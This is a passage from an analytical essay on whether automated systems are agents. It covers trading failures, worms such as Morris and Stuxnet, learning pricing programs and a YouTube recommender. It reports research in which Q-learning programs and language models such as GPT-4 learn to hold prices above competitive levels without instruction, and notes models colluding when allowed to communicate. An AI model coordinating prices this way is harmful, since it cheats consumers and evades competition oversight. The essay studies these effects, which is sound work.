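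When Power Peg worked properly in SMARS, it counted the shares it had traded and stopped at the right number, so its earlier actions affected its later ones. Without the counter, it kept sending orders however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but did not pass the information on. The fault that made Power Peg so destructive therefore also made it less of an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition.

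Both programs have high directness of impact but little of the other three characteristics that Chan and colleagues list. The mutual fund company left the timing and size of each sale to the algorithm, but a rule determined both from the previous minute's volume. The algorithm had a measurable target, 9% of volume, but no goal of getting a decent price, which the company presumably also wanted. It did no planning, because it only responded to volume that had already been traded. SMARS was even less goal-directed on the day of the failure, because its purpose was to fill customers' orders and it kept trading long after it had filled them.

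Neither program passes the adaptation test. The algorithm would have kept to 9% whether its sales moved the price by a hundredth of a per cent or by half. Many execution algorithms have a price limit, and a programmer could have added one to stop this algorithm from selling below a certain price. That would have made it safer, but it still would have failed the test, because a price limit is also a fixed rule, like the sensor comparison that Boeing later added to MCAS.

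At Knight, employees had to change the program themselves under extreme pressure, and one of their changes made things worse. They were also far too slow, because a program that makes nearly 90,000 trades a minute can do enormous damage before anyone reads the first error message.

### What the programmer knew

Lawyers have mostly decided who is responsible for such programs without asking whether the programs are agents. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 was a market maker, continuously offering both to buy and to sell. B2C2 made these offers through a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

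The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It could not do this if there were no orders to read, so Boonen made it always add an invented price to its internal list. For sales of ether, he set this price at 10 bitcoin per ether.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own market-making program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. By one estimate, that program made about 98% of the market-making trades on Quoine's exchange. On 19 April, Quoine's software closed out the positions of two customers who were trading with borrowed ether. It bought ether at the best price available, and B2C2's program sold it at about 10 bitcoin each, when the going rate was 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have fetched about 12 bitcoin at the normal rate. Quoine cancelled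 the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release one side from a contract if the other side knew that it was making a mistake. Nobody at B2C2 had agreed to these particular trades, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted. The trial judge looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program, as quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of contract, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. The court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to exploit this.

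Four of the five judges held that Boonen did not have the necessary knowledge and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. His reason for choosing the price makes this easier to accept. He needed some number to keep the program running when the order book was empty, and the trades depended on a later failure at Quoine.

The court's reasoning relied on B2C2's program being *deterministic*, which it defined as always producing the same output from the same input. It added that such a program cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. If a program does only what its programmer specified, it is natural to ask about the programmer.

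These two descriptions don't always go together. Once engineers freeze a trained network's policy, it can also give the same output for the same input, yet they may have no idea what it will do in an empty market. A script that picks between two prices at random is not deterministic, although its author knows both prices. The court's approach therefore seems to depend less on determinism than on whether a person wrote the responses in advance. It works well for scripted systems but gives much less guidance about a learned system, whose programmer may know the training method but little about any particular offer.

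### Limited or no human intervention

European Union law also defines algorithmic trading without referring to agency. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on financial markets, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". A system that only passes orders to an exchange does not count.

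In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, interpreted this definition broadly in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. According to the law firm Macfarlanes in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, automatically slicing a large order into smaller ones is enough to qualify. The 2010 algorithm would clearly qualify, and so would SMARS, even though Knight used it as a router. The rules still apply when a person approves each order if an algorithm has already set the price or quantity, although Chan and colleagues would say that this approval makes the program's impact less direct.

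ESMA describes a trading strategy as decision logic that "autonomously pursues a defined trading objective". This is close to the usual computer-science definition of an agent, but ESMA does not use it to decide who is responsible. The investment firm remains fully and solely responsible for compliance, even if it bought the algorithm from someone else.

*RTS 7* (2015), a set of EU technical standards for trading venues, also requires venues and their members to have a "kill functionality", an emergency means of cancelling orders. A person has to decide to use it, and at the rate of Knight's failure, a five-minute delay would have let through over 400,000 executions. ESMA therefore also expects "hard blocks", which reject orders automatically, including when a strategy has repeated itself more often than a set limit allows. Knight had no such control on the orders leaving SMARS.

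These rules are a poorer fit for programs that learn to trade. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6, the standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm, mentions artificial intelligence, and ESMA has not proposed separate rules for it. Instead, in a briefing it describes as non-binding, ESMA (2026) asks firms to cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment that RTS 6 already requires. It also expects compliance staff to understand how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. It says that firms setting their limits should consider whether a trading signal comes from a deterministic method and what extra risks reinforcement learning and similar techniques bring.

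A hard block can stop an oversized order whether a script or a trained network produced it. The testing rules are harder to apply to programs that retrain. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change, and several small changes can add up to a material one. This suits a script that a developer edits from time to time. But a program that retrains every night on the day's prices may behave slightly differently each morning, so the firm has to decide how much its behavior can change before it needs testing again.

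## Computer worms that spread without an operator

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. It runs mostly on computers that belong to other people, so its author usually has no way to stop it. Knight Capital struggled for 45 minutes with its faulty trading program, but that program ran on Knight's own servers, where the company could shut it down.

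In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, defines a worm as a program that can run by itself and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Many people call worms viruses too. Researchers at Xerox built the first programs called worms to do useful work, moving around an experimental network to reclaim file space, deliver mail and shut off idle workstations. They took the name from the "tapeworms" in a 1975 science fiction novel.

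### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm for the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show that network security was weak. He designed the worm to use little of each computer's time so that it would spread widely without attracting attention.

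The worm had four ways of getting into a computer. Two relied on faults in common programs, one for handling email and one for looking up other users. The worm also guessed passwords, and it used settings that let a user of one computer log in to another without a password. Once running on a new computer, it collected the addresses of other computers and tried to get into them.

Morris released it on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to hide that it came from Cornell. By early the next morning it had reached most of the country's major research centres. Some computers were running so many copies that they could do nothing else, and others crashed.

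### One in seven

Morris had foreseen that several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy, and normally did not install another if the computer reported one. Administrators could easily protect a clean computer by making it falsely report a copy. According to the Second Circuit, Morris got around this by making the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He also expected extra copies to disappear whenever someone shut the computer down, typically every week or two.

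Morris badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same computer. In Spafford's chronology, one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If it had answered yes to 225 checks, Morris's rule would have added about 32 copies in one night. Each new copy would have searched for computers to infect, causing more checks and therefore more copies. The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash had a similar fault, since its own sales could raise the trading volume that determined how much it sold.

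Spafford, who worked from the worm's code, describes the rule differently. One copy in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others. When two ordinary copies found each other on the same computer, one would quit, but only after a good while guessing passwords. On a heavily loaded computer the check could fail, and then both might carry on. The two accounts agree that roughly one arrival in seven ignored the limit, and Spafford considers this the likely main cause of the overload. His version also explains why the overload was so hard to reverse, since the overload itself could make the check fail.

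### A warning that arrived too late

When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message at 3:34 a.m. explaining how to stop the worm. The message took well over 24 hours to get through because the network and its computers were overloaded. Even if it had arrived promptly, it could only have told other people what to do, because the worm's code contained nothing that would halt its spread.

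Many administrators disconnected their computers, which blocked both the worm and news of the fixes. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere analysed the worm and published fixes, and most sites had removed it by the evening of Friday 4 November. Monitoring equipment still recorded infection attempts in early December, apparently from copies that nobody had found.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. *Internet Computer Virus* (1989), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, traced the press's figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's machines. Someone had apparently applied that percentage to the whole internet, though other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Spafford at first wrote that the worm had affected less than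 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000. Fifteen years after the event, his *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000.

The worm destroyed no files, but it wasted computing and staff time, which the Harvard researcher estimated cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage. The Second Circuit held that intending to get into the computers without authorisation was enough. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Morris had wanted or foreseen the damage, or whether the worm was an agent. In the Quoine case, by contrast, the programmer's knowledge when he wrote and ran the program was central.

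Spafford is more cautious than the court about Morris's purpose, because Morris has never explained himself in public. The code contains no instructions to cause damage, and Morris's later conduct fits his claim that he meant no harm. But Spafford thinks no one can work out a motive from the code, only that the worm would spread and avoid detection.

### Stuxnet's built-in target

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers found in 2010, was much more selective. In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the security company Symantec, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) conclude that the worm's final goal was to reprogram industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery in places such as power plants, and to hide the changes from the operators. In *Stuxnet analysis*, Ralph Langner, a specialist in such controllers, identifies a single target, the Iranian nuclear programme.

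The control computers in a sensitive plant often have no internet connection. Stuxnet could contact its makers from a connected computer, but they could not count on a link to the control computers, so they had to build their criteria for choosing a target into the worm. Stuxnet compared the equipment it found with a stored description and began its sabotage only if the two matched. If they did not match, it might still spread further.

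The same criteria later helped outsiders identify the target. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a study by the Institute for Science and International Security, examined the frequencies in Stuxnet's attack instructions. The frequencies, which control motor speed, pointed to the IR-1, a centrifuge that Iran used to enrich uranium. The institute thought Stuxnet could have caused a wave of centrifuge failures at Natanz, but mechanical faults were another possible explanation.

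Like Stuxnet, the Deep Space 1 spacecraft had to operate where its makers could not direct every step. Its Remote Agent software made its plans on board, whereas Stuxnet's makers did most of the planning themselves and gave the worm a finished attack with a condition for starting it. Makers may need a system to run independently because they can't communicate with it reliably, but that doesn't show whether they or the system chose the steps.

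### Viruses in a family tree of agents

Franklin and Graesser sketched a classification of agents modelled on biologists' classification of living things. Its top level separates biological, robotic and computational agents. Computational agents divide into software agents and artificial life, and software agents divide into task-specific programs, entertainment programs and computer viruses.

They give no separate reason for including viruses, but viruses fit their definition of an agent. A virus examines the files on a computer and changes some of them, which affects what it finds the next time it looks. Its agenda is to spread, and they accept an agenda that a programmer built in. When explaining that agents keep running over time, they also mention that users may be unable to call back a mobile agent on the internet, but they do not make this a condition of being an agent.

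Some viruses fit the definition better than others. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, describes *transient* viruses, which run briefly when someone starts an infected program, and *resident* viruses, which stay in the computer's memory until it restarts. A transient virus does nothing most of the time, like a payroll program between paydays, so it arguably fails the persistence condition. A worm fits the definition better than either kind of virus because it needs no host program.

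### Are viruses alive?

Franklin and Graesser's taxonomy of agents has a separate branch for artificial life, meaning creatures that inhabit simulated worlds. Spafford asked whether computer viruses are also artificial life, and compared them with a published list of nine properties of living things.

Computer viruses have several properties of living things. They contain a description of themselves, interact with their surroundings, keep working on many different machines and increase in number. They also stop working when cut into pieces, though unlike organisms, they work again when reassembled. Spafford denied that they have a metabolism, because a computer uses the same energy whether it is running a virus or a game. He also denied that they evolve, because programmers write the new variants that often appear, and a virus that disguises its copies by altering their form still does the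 same things.

Spafford's argument about reproduction bears most directly on agency. Viruses multiply, but he wrote that the "virus code is not itself the agent", because the computer does the copying. He compared the code to the blueprints for a photocopier. Someone could build the machine from the blueprints and then use it to copy them, but nobody would say that the blueprints had reproduced themselves.

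This is right about code that sits unused on a disk, but if it applied to running code, no program could be an agent, not even Remote Agent, because a computer carries out every program's instructions. The better candidate is the running program together with the machine that runs it, much as one might count a thermostat together with its boiler.

Spafford concluded that viruses are not alive, and that no refinement could make them so without drastically changing what "alive" means. This doesn't conflict with Franklin and Graesser's classification, because something can be an agent without being alive, like their thermostat. But Spafford's observation that all changes in viruses come from programmers also counts against viruses on the adaptation test.

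### Worms and the three tests

The Morris worm was an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, because the copies it left behind changed what later copies found and it kept running until someone stopped it. It is less clear whether the agent was each copy or the worm as a whole. A single copy lasted only until its computer shut down, while the whole worm lasted about a month. Copies on the same computer checked for one another, but they did not divide up the work or agree on targets, so the worm seems better described as thousands of simple agents than as one large one.

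Of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, the worm rates highest on directness of impact, since no person stood between it and the computers it entered. It rates low on underspecification because, although it found computers to attack without a list from Morris, he had written every means of getting in and the rules for choosing among them. Its objective could be measured by the number of computers it infected. However, its behaviour served only part of what Morris reportedly wanted, because the more it copied itself, the more people noticed. It tried its methods in a set order and did no planning beyond that.

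Stuxnet is more goal-directed than the Morris worm, and its behaviour looks much more deliberate, because it withheld its attack until it found particular equipment. But its makers wrote both the criteria for identifying that equipment and the attack, so it is only slightly more underspecified, and they did the long-term planning.

The Morris worm fails the adaptation test. Computers at the University of Pennsylvania were immune to it, yet they logged 210 attempts over about 12 hours. Each copy kept a list of computers it had infected or found to be immune, but it cleared those entries after 12 hours and could then try the same computers again. More importantly, the worm did not revise the one-in-seven rule when the extra copies began to crash the machines they were running on. A program that adjusted its behaviour to help it spread would have copied itself less often.

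Stuxnet changed over time because people rewrote it. Symantec later found an older version, built to damage the Natanz plant by closing valves. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues date this version to November 2007 at the latest, with development under way two years earlier. Later versions spread more aggressively, by more routes, and changed the speed of motors instead. A copy of the old version would have kept trying to close valves.

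Since 2025, security researchers and government agencies have documented malicious programs, some of them experimental, that query a language model as they run, either to get commands or to rewrite parts of their own code. Malware therefore no longer has to contain all of its commands and code in advance.

### Does escaping control make a program an agent?

A program that keeps acting after nobody can call it back is not necessarily an agent. When Morris could no longer direct his worm, it may be that nobody was directing it, rather than that the worm was directing itself. A car does not start choosing its route when its driver jumps out. Unlike the car, the worm responded to what it found, but it was still following rules that Morris had finished writing before he released it.

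People can also lose control of something that pursues no goal. If someone posts a private photograph online and thousands of people copy it, the owner can no more recall it than Morris could recall his worm, yet the photograph does nothing. Knight's trading program is a closer case because it did act, but it was less directed at any goal while the staff couldn't stop it than it was on an ordinary day.

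Conversely, Remote Agent pursued goals, but the ground team could shut it off at any time. If a system had to be beyond recall to count as an agent, Remote Agent would fail to qualify because its engineers had been careful.

Whether people can control a worm also depends partly on where it runs. Spafford suggested studying viruses on specially built computers, so different from ordinary ones that a virus made for them could not work anywhere else. If a researcher adapted the Morris worm to ten such machines, all connected to one power switch, it would look for other computers, guess passwords and apply the one-in-seven rule just as it did in 1988, but the researcher could stop it at any moment. The original worm was far more dangerous than this one would be, but it was no more of an agent.

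## Pricing and trading programs that learn

A pricing program that uses reinforcement learning works out by trial and error which price to charge in which circumstances. Its programmer supplies a list of prices, a measure of profit and a procedure for learning, but no initial pricing rule. The Morris worm, by contrast, could not revise its one-in-seven rule.

Economists worry that two pricing programs might learn to keep prices high together. Two shop owners who agreed to do this would be running a cartel. But competition authorities look for communication between sellers. According to Clark and Ershov (2023) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a company that adopts pricing software on its own would therefore not break the competition laws of most countries, whatever its program then learned to do.

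### A table of prices

*Q-learning* is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds a *Q-value*, the program's estimate of the total profit that will follow if it takes that action now and the best-rated actions afterwards. After each action the program updates one cell:

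new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*π* + *δ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *π* the profit just earned, and *s*′ the situation that follows. The last term is the highest Q-value in the row for *s*′. The learning rate *α* sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor *δ* sets how much future profits count.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs sell similar products in a simulated market. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone, was about 1.47. A monopolist owning both products would have charged about 1.93. Each program chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price,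 and remembered only the two prices from the previous round. Each program could therefore face 225 situations, and its table had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation.

Suppose both programs charged 1.78 in the last round. Under the market's demand formula, charging 1.78 again earns each of them 0.323. With *δ* at 0.95, earning that in every future round is worth 0.323 / 0.05 = 6.46. The program's Q-value for cutting its price to 1.58 is 6.50, so it makes the cut. This takes customers from the rival and earns 0.355. But the best Q-value in the row for the new situation is only 6.00, because the rival has usually responded to such cuts with a low price of its own. If *α* is 0.15, the cell becomes

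0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.43

This is less than 6.46, so the next time both programs have charged 1.78, this one will favor keeping that price. These Q-values are made up, but they show how the rival's retaliation can affect the values in the table even though the program has no concept of a rival.

A program that always took the action it rated highest would never learn how well the others worked. Calvano and colleagues therefore made their programs choose at random at first, and then less and less often.

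### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at each setting. They treated learning as complete once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Learning took 850,000 rounds on average at mid-range settings.

They measured the result as a share of the possible gain from collusion:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

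Δ is 0% under full competition and 100% when the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. With two sellers, it ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. At the most closely studied setting, Δ was 85%. When both programs settled on one constant price at that setting, the most common price was 1.78, about 21% above the competitive price. Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

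Calvano and colleagues explain that high prices alone don't show collusion. For economists, collusion also requires a scheme that rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for undercutting. To look for such a scheme, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both continue pricing as they had learned.

The other program retaliated in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, it cut its price to about 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The program that made the first cut ended up 3–4% worse off overall, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

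When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, it went down further, to about 1.55, as soon as it regained control, although its rival had not yet responded. The program behaved as though it expected a price war. If the pair had simply been drifting back to their usual prices, it would have raised its price.

Two further checks support this reading. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish anything, priced almost competitively, as did programs that gave little weight to future profits. At a *δ* of 0.35, Δ was only 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could arise because the list of prices did not include the exact competitive price.

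The programs learned this strategy themselves. The programmers chose the available prices, the reward and the learning procedure, none of which included a rule for retaliation, and the details of the strategy differed from session to session. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had each trained with a different partner, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. Each program had evidently learned to collude with one particular rival rather than how to collude in general.

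In another simulation, Klein (2021), *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had two programs take turns setting prices. They learned to collude when they had few prices to choose from. With more options, their prices moved in cycles but were still above the competitive level. In the simpler simulated market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful programs learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a choice that worked and changing one that didn't.

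### Collusion or poor learning?

A program can also keep its price high because it never learned that a lower one would be more profitable. Suppose it tries a price of 1.58 a few times early on, when its rival happens to be choosing very low prices at random. It records a poor result, moves on to other prices, and may rarely try 1.58 again.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argue in *Collusion by mistake* that too little exploration of this kind can explain seemingly collusive prices, and that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. Abada and Lambin (2020) had made a similar argument about simulated battery operators. A regulator could make these operators more competitive by intervening while their programs were learning.

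This explains some high prices, but not everything that Calvano and colleagues found. Their memoryless programs learned by the same procedure and found low prices. In about half of the sessions at their main setting, each program played the best possible response to the other's strategy, and on average the programs lost only 0.2% of their profit by not playing the best response. Δ also tended to be highest when exploration was extensive, though the kind of exploration may matter too. The punishments therefore look real. But a best response to a rival's strategy is only as sensible as that strategy, and each program learned its own from a limited set of experiences with the other.

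Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, mainly dispute that this could happen in a real market. They find that Q-learning reaches collusive strategies too slowly to matter for the firm's goals. The numbers above support this finding. At one price change a minute, 850,000 rounds take more than a year and a half, and a program with a *δ* of 0.95 gives profits 100 rounds ahead less than 1% of the weight it gives current profits. They also point out that the simulated firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would earn more. Firms would probably need a cartel agreement to coordinate this closely.

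Calvano and colleagues accept that the timescale is a problem, but note that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete. Den Boer and colleagues' objection makes Q-learning a much less plausible threat to shoppers, but it has little bearing on whether the programs are agents. A program can be choosing prices for the sake of profit even if it learns slowly, makes wrong estimates or would lose to a better program.

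### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for effects of pricing software in an actual market. Germany publishes detailed data on petrol prices, and pricing software that learns became widely available there in 2017. The data don't show which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred this from how prices changed.

1. They tracked four signs of the software: how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather.
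2. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.
3. A well-run station might both buy software and earn more for other reasons. To separate the two, they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since headquarters often helps to pay for new technology.

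Adopting the software raised margins by about 15%, according to Clark and Ershov, two members of the team. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Better demand forecasting alone is a hard way to explain this pattern, because it would also benefit stations with no competitors.

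The estimated rise in margins differed between versions of the study, but both versions found a larger rise where both of two stations adopted the software. Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft gave 12% overall and nearly 30% in those cases, and a working paper by the same team gave 9% and 28%. The 2020 draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which suggests that the software needed time to learn.

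It is less clear what, if anything, the software learned about competitors. Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a price cut immediately. That rule is simple enough for a programmer to write by hand, and it would discourage price cuts just as well as a learned punishment. Competing stations may also have bought the same product. The study is good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but much weaker evidence that learning was the reason.

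Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* uses better data, from Sweden, that show which station used which algorithm between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful of stations used artificial intelligence. They changed their prices far more often than the others, but their margins were somewhat lower on average. These stations are too few to refute the German result, but the finding suggests that the effect depends on the market.

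### Traders that learn to hold back

The program that sold E-mini contracts in the 2010 Flash Crash followed a fixed rule. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that use reinforcement learning instead. Yang (2025), who discussed the study at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model.

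Several traders in the simulation have private information about what an asset is worth. If one of them buys a lot at once, the price rises and reveals that information, so each has a reason to trade cautiously. Together they would earn the most if they all traded more cautiously than competition normally allows. The programs reached such profits "without agreement, communication, or intent", in one of two ways.

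In the first route, which Dou and colleagues call a *price-trigger strategy*, the traders hold back until the market price moves in a way that suggests one of them has traded aggressively. Then they all trade aggressively for a time. This works when there is little random trading, since otherwise the traders couldn't tell whether a rival had caused the price move. The second route is a learning error they call *over-pruning*. When a strategy loses money through bad luck, the program gives it a low rating and stops using it, so the rating never recovers. A lucky strategy stays in use, so later results correct its rating. If aggressive strategies have more variable results, the program drops more of them this way.

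Both sides of the dispute over pricing programs are therefore right in the same simulated market, depending on how noisy it is. A regulator who saw only the profits could not tell which side was right in a given case.

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that traders cannot collude if they have no agreement and no intent. He is right in the everyday sense of "collude", and using "coordinate" instead would avoid the dispute. The choice of word does not settle whether the programs are agents, because a system can pursue profit without intending to act with others.

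### Language models set the prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language models into nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, each model received its costs, an upper limit on sensible prices, prices and its own sales from up to 100 earlier rounds, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The models could communicate only through their prices, and neither received the demand formula.

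Both sellers in the main experiment used GPT-4, a 2023 model. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not suggest colluding. One version of the instructions repeated the point about profit, while the other added that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. They were substantially higher with the first, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

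| | Q-learning programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A numerical profit reward | An instruction in English to put long-run profit first |
| What it knew beforehand | Nothing about markets | Whatever its training text contained |
| Memory | The last round's prices | Up to 100 rounds, plus its own notes |
| Rounds | About 850,000 at middling settings | 300 |
| Outcome | 70–90% of the possible gain from collusion | Above competitive profits, and near monopoly profits with one set of instructions |

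The models' notes sometimes warned against price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reran earlier rounds after replacing a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, this raised the model's price by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. Fish and colleagues also erased the rest of the notes each time, which might itself have affected prices, but that can't easily explain why different sentences moved prices in opposite directions.

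There is less evidence that the models punished each other. With the first set of instructions, a model whose rival charged 0.10 less tended to charge about 0.01 less in the next round, and with the second set the response was even weaker. These are statistical patterns in ordinary play, whereas Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut and watched what followed.

The language models needed only 300 rounds, so the objection about timescale doesn't apply to them. Their training text may have helped, since it probably included accounts of price wars, whereas a Q-learning program has to learn retaliation from its own profits. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that published work on competition law, including their own paper, could teach later models to price this way.

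The latest version of the study, from August 2026, reports that the findings hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and for competing firms that use different pricing agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) tries to replicate a separate experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the markets between them without communicating. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate and did so to collude.

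### Still learning, or frozen?

The Q-learning programs are agents under Franklin and Graesser's definition, since they keep running and each price affects the situation in which they set the next one. The memoryless version fits the definition only while it is learning, when its profits affect its later choices. Its table has only one row, so once the table stops changing, it always charges the same price.

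The programs have all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics to a considerable degree. Underspecification is high because the programmers specified profit and left the strategy open, though the programs could pick from only 15 prices. The programs are strongly goal-directed, and in the simulations they set prices without human intervention. According to Clark and Ershov, software vendors say that most of their customers let the software do this too. Long-term planning is the least obvious characteristic, because a Q-learning program doesn't look ahead as Remote Agent did. But it does give up 0.355 now for the sake of later rounds, and its decisions depend on one another as Chan and colleagues require.

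When Calvano and colleagues forced the price cut, both programs were following strategies they had already settled on. The rival retaliated by changing its price under the same rule, just as a thermostat changes its output when the room cools, so the retaliation is not strong evidence that it passes the adaptation test.

Pairing the programs with new rivals comes much closer to the test, because the same price now led to different results. The programs, still updating their tables, changed their strategies. Δ fell at first, then rose again in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken, although it ended somewhat lower than before.

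But Calvano and colleagues had turned off random exploration for these new pairs, which would matter if conditions changed in a less visible way. Suppose a program and its rival both charge 1.78, and the rival's owner quietly removes the rival's ability to retaliate. Cutting the price would now be more profitable, but a program that no longer explores never tries the cut, so the 6.43 in its table does not change.

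| Condition of the program | It meets a rival with different habits | Its rival quietly stops retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and exploring | Learns a new strategy | Eventually tries a cut and lowers its price |
| Learning without exploring | Learns a new strategy | Keeps its price at 1.78 |
| Frozen | Keeps its old strategy | Keeps its price at 1.78 |

The first program passes the adaptation test, the second passes only for changes it can detect without trying anything new, and the third fails. All three could still hold identical tables on the day of the change, having charged the same prices until then. If the petrol-station software works as Assad and colleagues describe, it would belong with the learning programs, because it uses the results of its own prices to re-optimise itself.

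A language model doesn't fit neatly into the table. Its network was frozen throughout the experiment, so its rule for turning a complete prompt into a price never changed. But the prompt included recent results and the model's own notes, so the price it set in a given market situation could change as the notes did. The frozen network therefore shouldn't count against the language model, just as Remote Agent's fixed planning procedure shouldn't count against Remote Agent.

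Fish and colleagues did not test whether a model changes its policy when its prices start to have different effects. Their method would make this easy to test. They could return to round 100, replace the rival with one that never retaliates, and check whether the model changes its policy before round 300.

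## Recommender systems

A recommender system selects items to show a person from a catalogue too large to look through, such as YouTube's videos, a shop's products or a news site's articles. Some recommenders improve by trial and error, like the pricing programs that learn, but their results depend on people rather than on rival programs. What people see can change their tastes, so a recommender can get more clicks either by finding what someone already likes or by changing what they like.

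### The next click and the next few hours

The simplest learned recommenders estimate the chance that a user will click on each item, show the items with the highest estimates, and do not account for what happens after the click. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning can instead optimize the total reward over a sequence of recommendations.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program of the second kind that Google ran on YouTube.

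1. A neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers that represents their current interests, and updates the list as the history grows.
2. From this list, the program calculates a probability of recommending each of millions of videos.
3. It puts forward a selection of the likeliest ones. Other programs put forward videos too, and a separate model ranks all of them before the user sees any.
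4. If the user ignores a video, it earns no reward. If the user watches it, the program adds up the rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours.
5. Training makes the program more likely to recommend that video to similar users, and the size of the change depends on the total.

If *r* is the reward for recommending video *a* to a user in state *s*, the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

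*R* = *r*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + *r*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + *r*(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) + …

Suppose the reward is minutes watched. A two-minute clip that people tend to follow with 40 minutes of other videos earns 42, while a ten-minute video after which they usually close the page earns 10. A click predictor would score the two equally if people clicked on both equally often.

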